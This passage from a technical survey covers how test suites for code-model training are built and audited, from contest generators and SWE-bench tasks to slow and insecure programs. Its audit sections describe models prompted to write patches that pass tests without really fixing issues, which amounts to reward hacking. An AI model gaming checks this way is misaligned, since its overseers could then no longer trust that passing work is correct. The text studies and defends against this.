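In the pipeline of Wang and colleagues, the model lists the input constraints and the mistakes that contestants are likely to make. It then writes a single generator that takes settings on the command line, along with about 20 commands for running it. Their printed example is for the garden problem, in which a program has to connect up to seven important squares in a garden of at most 200. The settings are the numbers of rows, columns and important squares, and a type. One command is

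`./gen -n 10 -m 20 -k 7 -type corners`

which makes a garden of 10 rows and 20 columns with random flower counts. It puts important squares in the four corners and three more at random. Other commands make a garden of one square, a garden of 100 rows and two columns, and one with a single flower on every square. A similar generator for the block problem might have these commands:

| Command | Input | What it catches |
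|---|---|---|
| `./gen -n 1 -type negative` | One negative number | Programs that start `best` at 0 |
| `./gen -n 10 -type random` | Ten numbers of either sign | Basic errors in the method |
| `./gen -n 100000 -type random` | The longest list allowed | Slow programs |
| `./gen -n 100000 -type allmax` | The longest list, with every number at its maximum | Sums too large for a 32-bit integer |

Adding a meaningless label to a command changes the random seed and produces a new input of the same kind. Wang and colleagues released five versions of their tests, which run each command one to five times and average 25 to 98 tests per problem. But new seeds don't fill gaps in the list of commands. In the garden example, the only command that sets every flower count to its maximum uses a garden of five rows and five columns, so no test combines the largest garden with the largest counts.

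Cai and colleagues later measured three of these versions. The tests rejected 86.0% of wrong programs with one run per command, 88.8% with three and 89.4% with five. The last two runs added about 35 tests per problem but raised the rejection rate by only 0.6 percentage points. TPR fell from 85.7% with the smallest version to 83.8% with the largest, because each extra test gives a correct program another chance to fail.

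### What each kind of input adds

He and colleagues measured their suites with only the ten inputs that the model wrote directly, then added the ordinary generators, and finally the generators aimed at faulty programs. A problem gets either the general random generator, which they run 20 times, or the generators for output categories, so the comparison can't separate those two. The table gives average precision over four levels of difficulty, with TPR in brackets:

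| Programs written by | Direct inputs only | With ordinary generators | With targeted generators too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 42.4% (92.3%) | 64.7% (92.0%) | 79.2% (91.7%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 53.1% (97.2%) | 73.2% (96.1%) | 81.5% (95.4%) |
| GPT-4o | 80.9% (97.7%) | 91.2% (96.9%) | 93.2% (96.5%) |
| People | 62.7% (94.2%) | 76.8% (93.2%) | 79.1% (93.0%) |

Ordinary generators made the biggest difference for every group, and the loss in true positive rate was small. The targeted generators added 14.5 points of precision for the weakest model but only about two for GPT-4o and for people. Most of the 14.5 points came from the second-easiest level, where precision rose from 53% to 95%. A jump that large at one level could come from a few problems on which the weakest model repeated the same mistake.

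Each step also added more tests, so the larger number of tests may explain part of the gain. A comparison with the same number of ordinary random inputs would have shown how much the targeting contributed. Extra seeds helped only a little in CodeContests+, which suggests that the number of tests alone explains little of the gain, at least once a suite has varied generators.

*AutoCode* reports an experiment that removes one type of input at a time from a complete test suite. On 720 recent Codeforces problems with model-written programs, the full suite let 1.3% of wrong programs through. This rose to 1.7% without the exhaustive small inputs, 1.6% without the random and extreme ones, and 1.4% without those aimed at slow programs. These differences are close to the margin of error. The remaining two types can also catch most of what the missing one would have caught, so the small differences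 don't mean that each type is nearly useless. For example, a large random input can expose many slow programs even if it wasn't designed to.

### Measuring a suite on labelled programs

Wang and colleagues used their 1.72 million labelled human submissions to count usable problems, meaning those whose tests accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of incorrect ones. The largest version of their tests had almost twice as many usable problems as the original CodeContests. The smallest version had over 80% more usable problems than CodeContests, with about a quarter as many tests.

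This doubling is weak evidence that the new tests are better at catching wrong programs. On more than 4,000 problems, the old tests rejected nearly every correct program but already had a TNR of at least 90%. Valid inputs and suitable checkers would make many of those problems usable even if the new tests caught no additional wrong programs.

A suite's TNR means little without its TPR, as three measurements of the same datasets show. This table gives TNR first and TPR in brackets:

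| Tests | *AutoCode* | Cai and colleagues | Shi and colleagues, ordinary comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 92.3% (53.7%) | 81.5% (85.2%) | 76.3% (99.0%) |
| CodeContests+ | 91.4% (68.4%) | 89.4% (83.8%) | 85.7% (96.0%) |
| TACO | 88.5% (73.1%) | not measured | 83.7% (96.5%) |
| HardTests | 87.9% (74.2%) | 89.2% (68.1%) | 79.3% (98.3%) |

CodeContests has the highest TNR in the first column and the lowest in the other two. In the first measurement, its tests also rejected nearly half of the correct programs, and whatever caused those failures must have rejected many wrong programs too. Shi and colleagues removed invalid inputs before measuring, so their column is the best guide to how well the tests catch real mistakes. When they improved the validators for CodeContests+, TNR fell by 0.1 points because some wrong programs had failed only on invalid inputs.

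Some of the labels are wrong, as in the AtCoder audit. Wang and colleagues found one submission that printed 2 instead of 3 but had passed the official Codeforces tests.

### Learning from programs that slip through

Wrong programs that pass a suite show where it is weak. Cai and colleagues built CodeContests-O by feeding this information back to a model, in the following steps:

1. GPT-5 analyses the problem and writes a generator with a set of commands.
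2. The pipeline runs the resulting tests on known correct and wrong submissions.
3. It gives the model a report of wrong programs that passed, correct programs that failed, and any errors in the generator or reference solution.
4. The model looks for the causes, edits the relevant parts of the generator, and replaces or adds commands.
5. The pipeline repeats steps 2 to 4 until TPR reaches 95% and TNR reaches 90%, or until it has completed three rounds.

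| Round | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| 1 | 89.2% | 89.6% |
| 2 | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 89.4% | 90.9% |

The finished tests have a TNR 9.4 points higher than the original CodeContests tests, but 7.9 of those points were present before any feedback, and three rounds of feedback added only 1.5. This gain is small partly because the stopping rule ends attempts to catch wrong programs on a problem once it has reached both targets. Feedback improved TPR more, and nearly all of that improvement came in the first round.

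*CodeHacker*, by Shi and colleagues, searches for an input that breaks one particular program. Its targets are about 6,000 submissions that the contest site rejected but the CodeContests+ tests accepted. An AI agent reads the program and looks for a weakness. It can run the program on small inputs to check a suspicion, or calculate how many operations the program would need in the worst case. It then writes a generator for a full-sized attack input. The attack succeeds if the validator accepts the input, the reference solution handles it correctly and the target fails.

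Some tests need specialised mathematics to construct. Programs sometimes compare long strings by comparing short numbers calculated from them, called hashes. Two different strings can have the same hash, but random inputs almost never contain such a pair, so a generator constructs one. Only about 0.4% of submissions used this kind of hashing, and the generator's tests made all of them fail.

Adding the successful attacks to the CodeContests+ tests raised TNR from 85.7% to 96.3% on ordinary problems and from 84.0% to 96.1% on those with special judging rules. The share of wrong programs that passed therefore dropped by about three quarters. TPR fell by about 0.2 points in both groups.

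Success depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of its targets when it could reason at length before answering and 23.8% when it couldn't. GPT-5-Mini broke 51.4%, or 46.6% when it couldn't revise failed attempts. These are 2025 models, so current ones would probably find more failures.

The 96% figure is probably too high for new programs. Shi and colleagues aimed their attacks at wrong submissions from the same dataset they used to measure TNR, and a test built to break a program will naturally reject it. Cai and colleagues also evaluated their tests on the submissions that had supplied the feedback. A fairer method would split each problem's wrong submissions into two groups, use one to improve the tests, and measure TNR only on the other.

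Some evidence suggests that the attacks also work on other programs. When Shi and colleagues used the stronger tests to judge new programs from several models, the share that passed fell from 83.3% to 81.6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 51.0% to 47.5% for Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning. The new tests rejected about 2% and 7%, respectively, of the programs that had passed the old ones. The TNR on these new programs is still unknown, because nobody knows how many of the programs that passed the stronger tests are wrong.

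Feedback can also come from programs without official verdicts. In *EvolveCoder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite existing problems as harder ones and write about 20 assertions for each. Eight open models then wrote eight solutions each, and the pipeline recorded which of the 64 solutions passed which tests. In the first part of each improvement round, the test-writing model sees the two most successful solutions and three that behave very differently, and writes tests for cases the suite doesn't cover. In the second part, it sees five solutions that pass and fail nearly the same tests, and has to write tests that some of them pass and others fail.

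The pipeline deletes tests that fewer than 10% of the solutions pass, since those tests probably have wrong expected outputs. It also keeps at most five tests with the same pattern of passes and failures. Over three rounds, the average suite grew from 11 tests to 35, and the share of solutions that passed fell from 43.8% to 31.2%.

These tests have no TNR because the rewritten problems have no contest site to give a verdict. The lower pass rate could mean that the tests catch more wrong programs, that they wrongly reject more correct ones, or both. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that the drop alone doesn't prove the tests are better, and that they can't guarantee the assertions are right. For example, if seven of the 64 solutions to the block problem start `best` at 0, an assertion that expects 0 for an all-negative list is kept under the 10% rule, and every correct program fails it.

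The rule can also delete the best tests for hard problems. If only six solutions are correct, a valid test that all the others fail has a pass rate of 9.4%, so the rule deletes it. *ACE* (2026), in which a single model alternates between writing solutions and attacking them, has a milder version of the same problem. It removes only tests that every candidate fails, on the grounds that their inputs are usually invalid, but every candidate can also fail a valid test when none of them is correct. A pipeline with a trusted reference solution and a validator can keep such tests.

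*Code-A1* (2026) trains a second model to write tests and rewards it more when the first model's programs fail them. The tests can then keep up as the programs improve and their mistakes become subtler. Rewarding failures alone would also encourage invalid inputs and wrong expected outputs, so this training needs reliable checks on both.

### Human mistakes and model mistakes

The programs used to build a test suite affect which mistakes it catches. Ma and colleagues found that suites built mainly from model-generated data missed wrong programs written by humans much more often than wrong programs written by models. When they compared which tests each program failed, the models' mistakes clustered tightly, while human mistakes were widely spread.

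SAGA uses human submissions to build tests. A model extracts the special cases and limits handled by ten correct solutions to a problem. It also compares a contestant's accepted solution with the same person's last failed attempt, since the difference often shows exactly what was wrong. The model then uses both analyses to write scripts that generate test inputs, and a reference solution produces the expected outputs.

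SAGA, which builds tests by studying both correct solutions and failed attempts, caught 90.6% of wrong human submissions with 50 tests on each of 270 recent problems. The same number of random inputs caught 81.1%. A version of SAGA that studied only correct solutions caught 88.0%, and one that studied only failed attempts caught 88.2%. The version that studied only correct solutions can't have gained from seeing the wrong submissions it was tested on, so most of the improvement over random inputs doesn't depend on overlap between those submissions and the failed attempts SAGA studied.

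A test suite that misses human mistakes is less of a problem for training data, since models write the candidate programs. A suite aimed at models' mistakes could filter better, even if it scores worse on human submissions. But a model that writes both the programs and the tests may overlook the same case in both. Ma and colleagues saw signs of this on AtCoder problems, where models' programs did much better on tests the models had written than on the official ones. Human submissions can include mistakes the model might not anticipate, but developers still need to measure TNR on programs from the model they are training.

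### Cost and benefit

Writing the tests is fairly cheap. The model calls for all 26,600 problems in HardTests cost about $6,000, or 23 cents per problem. Feedback adds more model calls and many more program runs, which Cai and colleagues name as the main limitation of their method. *CodeHacker* needs a separate search for every wrong program that passes the existing tests, and human help with the validators and checkers of some hard problems. A smaller model can do part of the work. Ma and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on SAGA's results for 15,000 problems, and 50 of its tests caught 89.4% of wrong submissions, almost as many as the full method.

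Running the tests can cost more in the long run than building them, because reinforcement learning runs them at every step. Wang and colleagues say that judging programs during training takes about as much computing as updating the model. Their own measurement took over 300 million program runs on a cluster of 25,000 processor cores. Spending more on choosing better tests can therefore save money overall. CodeContests-O has about 40 tests per problem and a slightly higher TNR than the largest version of CodeContests+, which has about 97. Judging 2,048 candidates, as in one training step of *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, would take at most about 82,000 runs with the smaller suite and 199,000 with the larger one. Both numbers would be lower if the pipeline stopped testing each program at its first failure.

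If one candidate in 20 is correct, Cai and colleagues' three rounds of feedback would raise precision from 30% to 34%. On ordinary problems, *CodeHacker* would raise it from 26% to 58% at best, assuming that its tests work as well on new programs as on the programs they targeted. Neither method would change the training set much for easy problems that the model usually solves. The searches that take the most compute make most sense for hard problems where many wrong programs still pass.

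## Tests taken from real software repositories

A contest statement defines the right output for every valid input, whereas a task from a software repository starts with an issue, which is a bug report or a feature request. The model has to change the existing code to resolve the issue. People usually write the issue before anyone knows the solution, while developers write the tests once they have one.

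### How a merged change becomes a task

On GitHub, developers propose a change as a pull request, and a project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects to build the benchmark *SWE-bench*. They selected merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests with and without the rest of the change, and kept a pull request only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 pull requests, which became the benchmark's tasks. The average issue has 195 words and the average codebase 438,000 lines.

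A candidate patch has to pass two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the merged patch is applied, so they check the new behaviour. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the merged patch, so they check that the candidate hasn't broken anything else. The median SWE-bench task has 51 tests for existing behaviour, but 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test.

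Suppose the faulty block program is a function in a library, and a user reports that it returns 0 when every number is negative. The developer's patch starts `best` at the first number. An empty list has no first number, so the developer also makes the function raise an error with the message "empty list", and adds two tests:

| Test | Old code | Merged patch |
|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, −4 gives −1 | returns 0 and fails | passes |
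| An empty list raises the error "empty list" | returns 0 and fails | passes |

A model that is given only the issue may fix the all-negative case without changing how the code handles an empty list. Its patch does what the user asked but fails the second test. Another patch might handle the empty list as the developer did but return −1 for every all-negative list. It passes both tests, although the answer for −5, −2 should be −2.

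The before-and-after check can't detect either problem, because it runs the tests only on the old code and the merged patch. Training collections such as SWE-Gym rely on the same check. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) released SWE-Gym, which has 2,438 Python tasks, in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*.

The merged patch serves as the reference solution, but the expected outputs usually come from the developer, who wrote them into the tests by hand. This solves the oracle problem for a few cases. There is normally only one merged patch per issue, so a pipeline can't compare several trusted solutions.

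### Wrong patches that pass

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, June 2026) measured how many tasks accept a wrong patch. The audit covered 49 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench screened by software engineers, and 16 from *R2E-Gym* (2025), a training collection. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, tried to write patches that would pass a task's tests without properly fixing the issue. It had up to three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, with logs of its failures, and one on R2E-Gym. The audit then ran each patch against the project's own tests.

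At least one patch passed on 14 of the SWE-bench tasks (reported as 28.5%) and on four of the R2E-Gym tasks (25%). Rajan called the R2E-Gym figure a lower bound because the attack was weaker.

Running the tests confirmed that the patches passed, but not that they were wrong. A model that tries to write a bad fix can write the right one by accident. Rajan later compared each patch with the merged one and ran both on extra inputs. On three of the 14 tasks, the only patches that passed did the same as the merged patch, so the revised paper lowers the rate to 22.4%. A patch that behaves differently may also be a legitimate alternative, and the count depends on how strict the definition is:

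| A task counts if a passing patch... | Tasks (of 49) |
|---|---|
| was meant to be wrong (June version) | 14 |
| behaves differently from the merged patch on some input | 11 |
| looked wrong to a person who read it | 8 |
| behaves differently on an input that the issue describes | 4 |

The sample is small and comes from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects. Even if it were random, the 22.4% would be compatible with a true rate from 13% to 36%. The R2E-Gym figure is weaker still, because Rajan had not stored those patches and their descriptions suggest that some behaved the same as the merged patch. The tests for at least two of the four tasks probably did accept a wrong patch, but 25% is no longer a lower bound. The June figures still circulate, for example in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic checking.

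Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, found more weak tasks. When it could see part of the merged patch, it produced patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the merged one on 28 of the 49 tasks. Without that help, the rate was 32%. The lower figure is the better guide to training, where the model doesn't see the merged patch.

A much larger audit in *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found weak tests. It covered 17,861 tasks that had passed the before-and-after check, drawn from three collections including R2E-Gym. An AI agent wrote alternative patches and ran the tests on them. On 30% of the tasks, a plausible but wrong patch earned the full reward.

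These rates show what the tests allow, but the quality of a training set depends on what models submit. Rajan also looked for wrong fixes among passing patches in two public training sets, using models to judge them. The audit confirmed 324 wrong fixes among 5,016 patches in SWE-smith (6.5%) and nine among 384 in NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces (2.3%). In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a far higher share in SWE-Gym, where 26% of 1,854 distinct passing patches by a nine-billion-parameter model were wrong.

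Part of the gap comes from what each audit counted. In Open-SWE-Traces, Rajan did not review 164 patches that differed from the merged patch only on inputs unrelated to the issue. Zhang and colleagues counted only regressions, where a patch changes behavior that the old code and the merged patch share, and these are often unrelated to the issue. Both methods therefore miss some wrong patches. However, when two of the researchers checked 15 of the supposed regressions by hand, one agreed with only 10 of the verdicts and the other with 12, so some of the 26% may be acceptable patches.

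### Adding tests to catch them

Gupta and Joshi say that adding tests trades false positives for false negatives, so fewer wrong patches pass but more correct ones fail. Rajan had a model write more tests for 11 tasks with low quality scores. Of the 105 new tests that clearly passed or failed, 65 (61.9%) failed on the merged patch. One of them required a function to decode special characters for web pages, though the function is meant to encode them. A suite containing that test would reject every correct patch.

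Running each new test on the merged patch catches this kind of mistake and is much more reliable than reading the test. A model that only read the tests judged that they had repaired seven of the eight tasks with a real weakness, but running them confirmed only one repair. A useful test also has to pass on the merged patch and fail on the wrong one, and some tests passed on both. Rajan eventually obtained useful tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith.

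A test can meet both conditions and still reject a different correct patch if it checks a detail the issue leaves open. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping a new test only if it accepted every other passing patch they had not found to be wrong. This left 493 tests on 143 tasks. These tests caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches in a later sample, mainly because many tasks had no new test.

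### Correct patches that fail

In the SWE-Gym audit from November 2026, Zhang and colleagues mainly studied the opposite error, in which tests reject correct patches. They started with 2,265 usable tasks and removed some, including those with a broken environment or a seriously defective issue. For the remaining 2,001, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each examined every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests and judged whether it could reject a correct patch.

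If either model flagged an assertion, an agent built on each model wrote a "witness", a patch that follows the issue but differs from the merged patch in the detail that the assertion checks. For the block function, a witness would fix the all-negative case and leave the handling of an empty list unchanged. The task counted as flawed if a witness failed the tests and the model that wrote it judged it a reasonable reading of the issue. On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the models gave different or uncertain verdicts, each model reviewed the other's witness and the two debated. This review cleared 171 of the tasks.

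In the end, 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks (55%) rejected a reasonable fix. Both models confirmed this for 963 of them, and only one did for the other 128. The models' initial flags also agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Running the witness proves that the tests reject it, but whether the witness is a reasonable fix is still a judgement, and two models can share a bias. Two of the researchers therefore reviewed 45 flagged assertions without seeing the verdicts. They agreed that for 33 of them, neither the issue nor the code settled what the assertion required. In 30 assertions from tasks that the audit had kept, one reviewer found this problem three times and the other found it once. The 55% may therefore be somewhat too high, but the problem is clearly common.

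About half of the verdicts involve behaviour that the issue doesn't request, like the error for an empty list. Others involve unspecified names, exact wording or arbitrary design choices. In one pandas task, the issue requests a warning when people use an outdated feature, and the test requires the developers' exact words. All eight attempts in one training group added a warning. The two that reproduced the developers' sentence were rewarded, and four others failed only because of their wording.

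Flawed tests are especially common on tasks that look hard. The nine-billion-parameter model attempted each task in a sample of 512 original tasks eight times. Of the tasks it never solved, 74% had tests that reject correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

Audits of benchmarks have found similar flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't reliably solve, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the newer SWE-Bench Pro were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of that benchmark.

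METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives a much lower figure. Project maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 SWE-bench Verified issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. But this check covers only the few patches that models submitted, whereas the SWE-Gym audit searched for a reasonable patch that would fail. OpenAI also chose tasks where flaws were likely. If its 138 tasks included every flawed task in the benchmark, the overall rate would be about 16%.

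### Repairing the issue instead of the tests

Zhang and colleagues repaired tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue, and almost always left the tests unchanged. In one task, the issue specified which error to raise when removing a nonexistent permission, but not the error's message. The model solved the task in none of eight attempts. After the researchers added the message to the issue, it succeeded in seven.

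Such repairs can reveal too much of the solution. In another task, the test calls an internal part of the program directly, so the added requirement has to name that part, which reveals where to make the change. Two models checked each repair for leaks, and the repaired task had to pass the whole audit again. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs were accepted. The average number of successes in eight attempts rose by 2.1 on repaired tasks and did not change on unmodified tasks that the researchers measured again. The released collection has 1,087 tasks, most of which never needed a repair.

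To find out whether the audit improves training, the researchers trained the same model with reinforcement learning on several sets of 512 tasks. The original and audited sets had about the same difficulty. A third set replaced the original tasks that the model never solved with ones it sometimes solved, a cheap filter that requires no audit. A fourth added the tests against regressions to the audited set. The table gives the average percentage of attempts that succeeded on tasks not used in training, over three runs per set:

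| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, second version |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

The audited tasks beat the original ones by 2.4 and 2.7 points on the two benchmarks. The two groups of runs overlapped on each benchmark, but when the benchmarks were averaged, all three audited runs gained more than any original run. If the choice of set made no difference, the audited runs would take the top three places out of six by chance one time in 20. The result is promising, but it comes from one model and one collection.

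The comparison also gives little evidence about repairs, because only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired issue. It mostly shows the benefit of removing flawed tasks and replacing them with sound ones.

The filter did not match this because it removes tasks on which every attempt fails. The training method compares attempts at the same task, so the model learns almost nothing from these tasks anyway. The filter keeps flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves, and those do affect training. They made up 17% of the original set and supplied about a fifth of the groups of attempts that the model could learn from.

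The extra tests made no detectable difference. They covered just over a quarter of the tasks, and the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so we can't tell from the scores whether the model had stopped writing such patches. Liu and colleagues reported better scores from stronger tests in Arctic-SWE, where the tests for 4,889 tasks had been too weak, but those scores came from single training runs.

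### What counts as a correct patch

Maintainers' approval of a patch is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. METR showed maintainers 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, without saying who wrote them, and the maintainers approved about 68%. In 5.2% of Arctic-SWE's tasks, the merged patch did not fix the issue, though some of these patches may have been good changes that addressed something else.

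Requiring a candidate to behave exactly like the merged patch would also turn every incidental choice into a requirement. Zhang and colleagues call a patch correct if it resolves the problem as described and breaks no existing behaviour. Details that the model could infer from the repository, such as a naming convention, still count as requirements. By this definition, a test for the developers' exact wording can be unfair to a model that wasn't given that wording, even if the test is a sensible way to protect the project from later changes.

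The definition doesn't settle every case. One issue reports that a function mishandles zero-dimensional arrays and traces the fault to a call, which it demonstrates on a plain integer. The test also checks an integer. One model in the audit judged that this went beyond the issue, while the other judged that a fix that leaves integers wrong hasn't resolved the problem. Both readings are defensible, and the researchers removed the task after trying to repair it.

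A practical way to test a description is to have someone work from it. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) revised unclear instructions and gave them to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the merged patch. They kept a revision only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. A pass shows that the text gives enough information for one good solution, though other good solutions might still fail the tests.

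### The direction of error

Shi and colleagues found that contest suites with valid inputs and revised checkers accepted about 96% of correct programs. When contest suites reject many correct programs, the cause is usually a fault that a pipeline can fix without changing the problem statement. In repositories, many false negatives come from mismatches between the issue and the tests, so they remain even if every test runs properly.

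The 55% for SWE-Gym can't be compared directly with a contest suite's TPR, because it is a share of tasks and TPR is a share of correct patches. To see how often the flaws affected real attempts, Zhang and colleagues disabled the flagged assertions where they could and reran failed attempts on flawed tasks, and about 20% passed. The true share that failed only because of a flagged assertion is probably higher, since nearly half of the assertions couldn't be disabled automatically. However, some of the patches that passed could have had other faults.

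Repository tests also accept many wrong patches, and human reviews may understate this. People have a reason to look for flaws in a task when a strong model fails it, but nobody investigates a pass. In SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues classified 141 tasks as having unstated requirements and only 34 as having insufficient tests. They repaired or discarded all of these, but Rajan then found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

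Fixing one error can easily worsen the other. For a contest problem, a pipeline can run the reference solution on thousands of new inputs, because the problem statement defines the correct outputs. If it ran the merged patch for the block function on new inputs in the same way, it would record the error that the patch raises for an empty list as the expected result, and every patch that left that case alone would fail.

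## What a passing result does not check

Even a test suite that rejected every wrong program would check only outputs. A program can pass every test and still be too slow or easy to attack, and the reasoning paired with it in the training data can be false. Some of these flaws affect the output when a test uses the right input, so better tests can catch them. To catch the rest, the pipeline has to measure something other than the output.

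### Slow programs

In the tree problem of He and colleagues, the slow solution walks the whole path from each node to the root. A fast solution starts at the root and finds each node's distance by adding one branch to its parent's distance, so a tree of 100,000 nodes takes about 100,000 steps whatever its shape. Both solutions print the same sum for every tree. The slow solution is fast enough on random trees and fails only when the tree is close to a single chain and the pipeline enforces a time limit.

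A program can also pass tests on small inputs but need too much memory on large ones. A program for the block problem that keeps the sum of every block has to store only 55 sums for a list of ten numbers. For 100,000 numbers, it needs about 40 gigabytes at eight bytes per sum, while the sample problem shown by Li and colleagues has a limit of 256 megabytes.

Li and colleagues checked 50 passing programs from CodeContests by hand and classed 46% as "false positive or slow". Only 2 of the 50 (4%) were wrong, while another 21 (42%) gave right answers too slowly or with too much memory. Some later papers, including the one by He and colleagues, incorrectly quote the 46% as the share of slow programs alone. With such a small sample, the true share of slow programs could be anywhere from about 30% to 55%.

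Before Li and colleagues added tests, 26% of passing programs had slowness as their only fault. The new tests did little to remove these programs, probably because mutation rarely turns a short input into a very long one.

In HardTests, 30.0% of wrong model-written programs were too slow, about twice the share among wrong human-written programs. The models were from 2024. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) reports figures for newer models, but it counts failed test cases instead of programs. On problems with a known efficient solution, 30.2% of the failed test cases were timeouts, 46.6% were wrong answers and 23.2% were crashes.

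Models varied widely around this average. Programs from Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rarely ran out of time, while those from two mid-sized Gemma 3 models did so on 60% to 70% of their failed cases. Programs from the weakest models mostly gave wrong answers. Slow programs may therefore be most common among models that can find a working method but not a fast one.

A pipeline can also run programs on large worst-case inputs with limits on time and memory. Input generators can make these inputs quickly, but running the tests takes a lot of compute because a slow program keeps running until it reaches its time limit. Limits that are too tight also reject correct programs.

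### Measuring speed beyond the time limit

A time limit doesn't distinguish a program that barely meets it from one that is ten times faster. Chambon and colleagues wanted to reward faster programs, but the original CodeContests tests were too small and took only 0.088 seconds to run on average. So they generated larger inputs and compared each program's running times with those of correct human solutions. The table shows their results for a seven-billion-parameter model after ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correctness. The last two columns follow from the definition of the ranking and the model's overall success rate.

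| Requirement | Share of the model's programs | Share of its correct programs | Share of human solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct and in the faster half | 18.0% | 41% | 50% |
| Correct and in the fastest 30% | 7.7% | 18% | 30% |
| Correct and in the fastest 10% | 1.9% | 4% | 10% |

Much of the drop from 43.5% to 18.0% is expected, because half of the human solutions also fall outside the faster half by definition. The model's correct programs were somewhat slower than people's, and very fast ones were rare.

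Rewarding a shorter average running time barely helped. The best version raised the share in the faster half to 21.7%, compared with 20.6% for better tests with the ordinary reward. Ranking each program against human solutions on every large test worked much better. With a threshold at the fastest 30%, the share in the faster half rose to 31.3% and the share in the fastest 30% to 19.1%, with no loss of correctness.

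This check needs many human solutions for comparison and a separate group of machines for reliable timing. It also works on relatively few problems. Of the 12,275 problems that Chambon and colleagues started with, only 1,302 had clean enough data and enough variation in running time.

### Insecure programs

A contest program only has to handle valid inputs, but real software also receives inputs from attackers. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 cases in which developers of Python projects had written a feature with a security flaw and later fixed the flaw. The researchers removed the feature and asked an AI agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention security. The functional tests came from the version before the fix, and the security tests from the fix. In every task, the original flawed code passes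 the functional tests and fails the security tests.

The most successful agent, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, passed the functional tests on 57.0% of the tasks but passed both the functional and security tests on only 11.8%, so about 79% of its working solutions were insecure. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent program OpenCode, with the newer model GPT-5.4, passed the functional tests on 93.0% of the tasks and both kinds of test on 28.5%, so 69% of its working solutions were insecure. The insecure shares are probably much higher than they would be for ordinary code, since Zhao and colleagues chose features that people had already got wrong.

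One of the tasks is to write a function in the web framework Django that checks a password. If an account has no usable password, the secure version runs a fake check that takes as long as a real one. The agent's version immediately reported that the password was wrong. That answer was correct, so comparing outputs can't detect the flaw, but an attacker could use the difference in response time to learn which usernames exist.

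Other flaws do show up in the output. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on CWEval, a set of 119 short tasks in five programming languages. Each task has functional tests and a security test that runs the program on an attack input. The models wrote 100 programs per task, or 380,800 in total. Among the newest flagship models, the share of all programs that passed the functional tests but failed the security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since 94% of Gemini's programs passed the functional tests, about 30% of those that passed were insecure.

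For nearly every model, almost all the working programs failed the test for log injection. These programs copy a user's message into a log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can send a message whose second line looks like a genuine log entry. A test with such a message catches the flaw if its expected output is right. But if that output comes from a reference solution with the same flaw, the pipeline records the forged entry as correct.

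How often working programs are insecure also depends on the programming language. When a task involved checking a digital signature, 73% of working programs in Go were insecure, compared with 4% in Python. The Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted algorithm, which prevents the mistake that made the Go programs insecure. Giving the model a safer library may therefore take less work than filtering out insecure programs afterwards.

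### Checks for security

Static analysis searches code for known insecure patterns without running it. It is fast and needs no calls to a model, but it may not find anything useful. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) calculates a program's reward as 0.6 times its test score plus 0.4 times a security score from the analyser Bandit. Bandit found no problems in any program in the pilot evaluation, so every program got the same security score, which can't train a model to prefer one program over another.

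Le and colleagues propose FALCON, in which a model writes scripts that attack the program and don't need expected outputs. The pipeline records what the program does under attack, such as the commands it runs, and uses fixed rules to detect signs of a successful attack. A model judges only the unclear cases. Another check discards scripts that fake an attack, for example by performing the dangerous operation themselves.

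On CWEval, the methods performed as follows:

| Method | Insecure cases caught | Secure cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis with CodeQL | 34% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 reads the code | 72% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 reads the record of a run | 99.8% | 24% |
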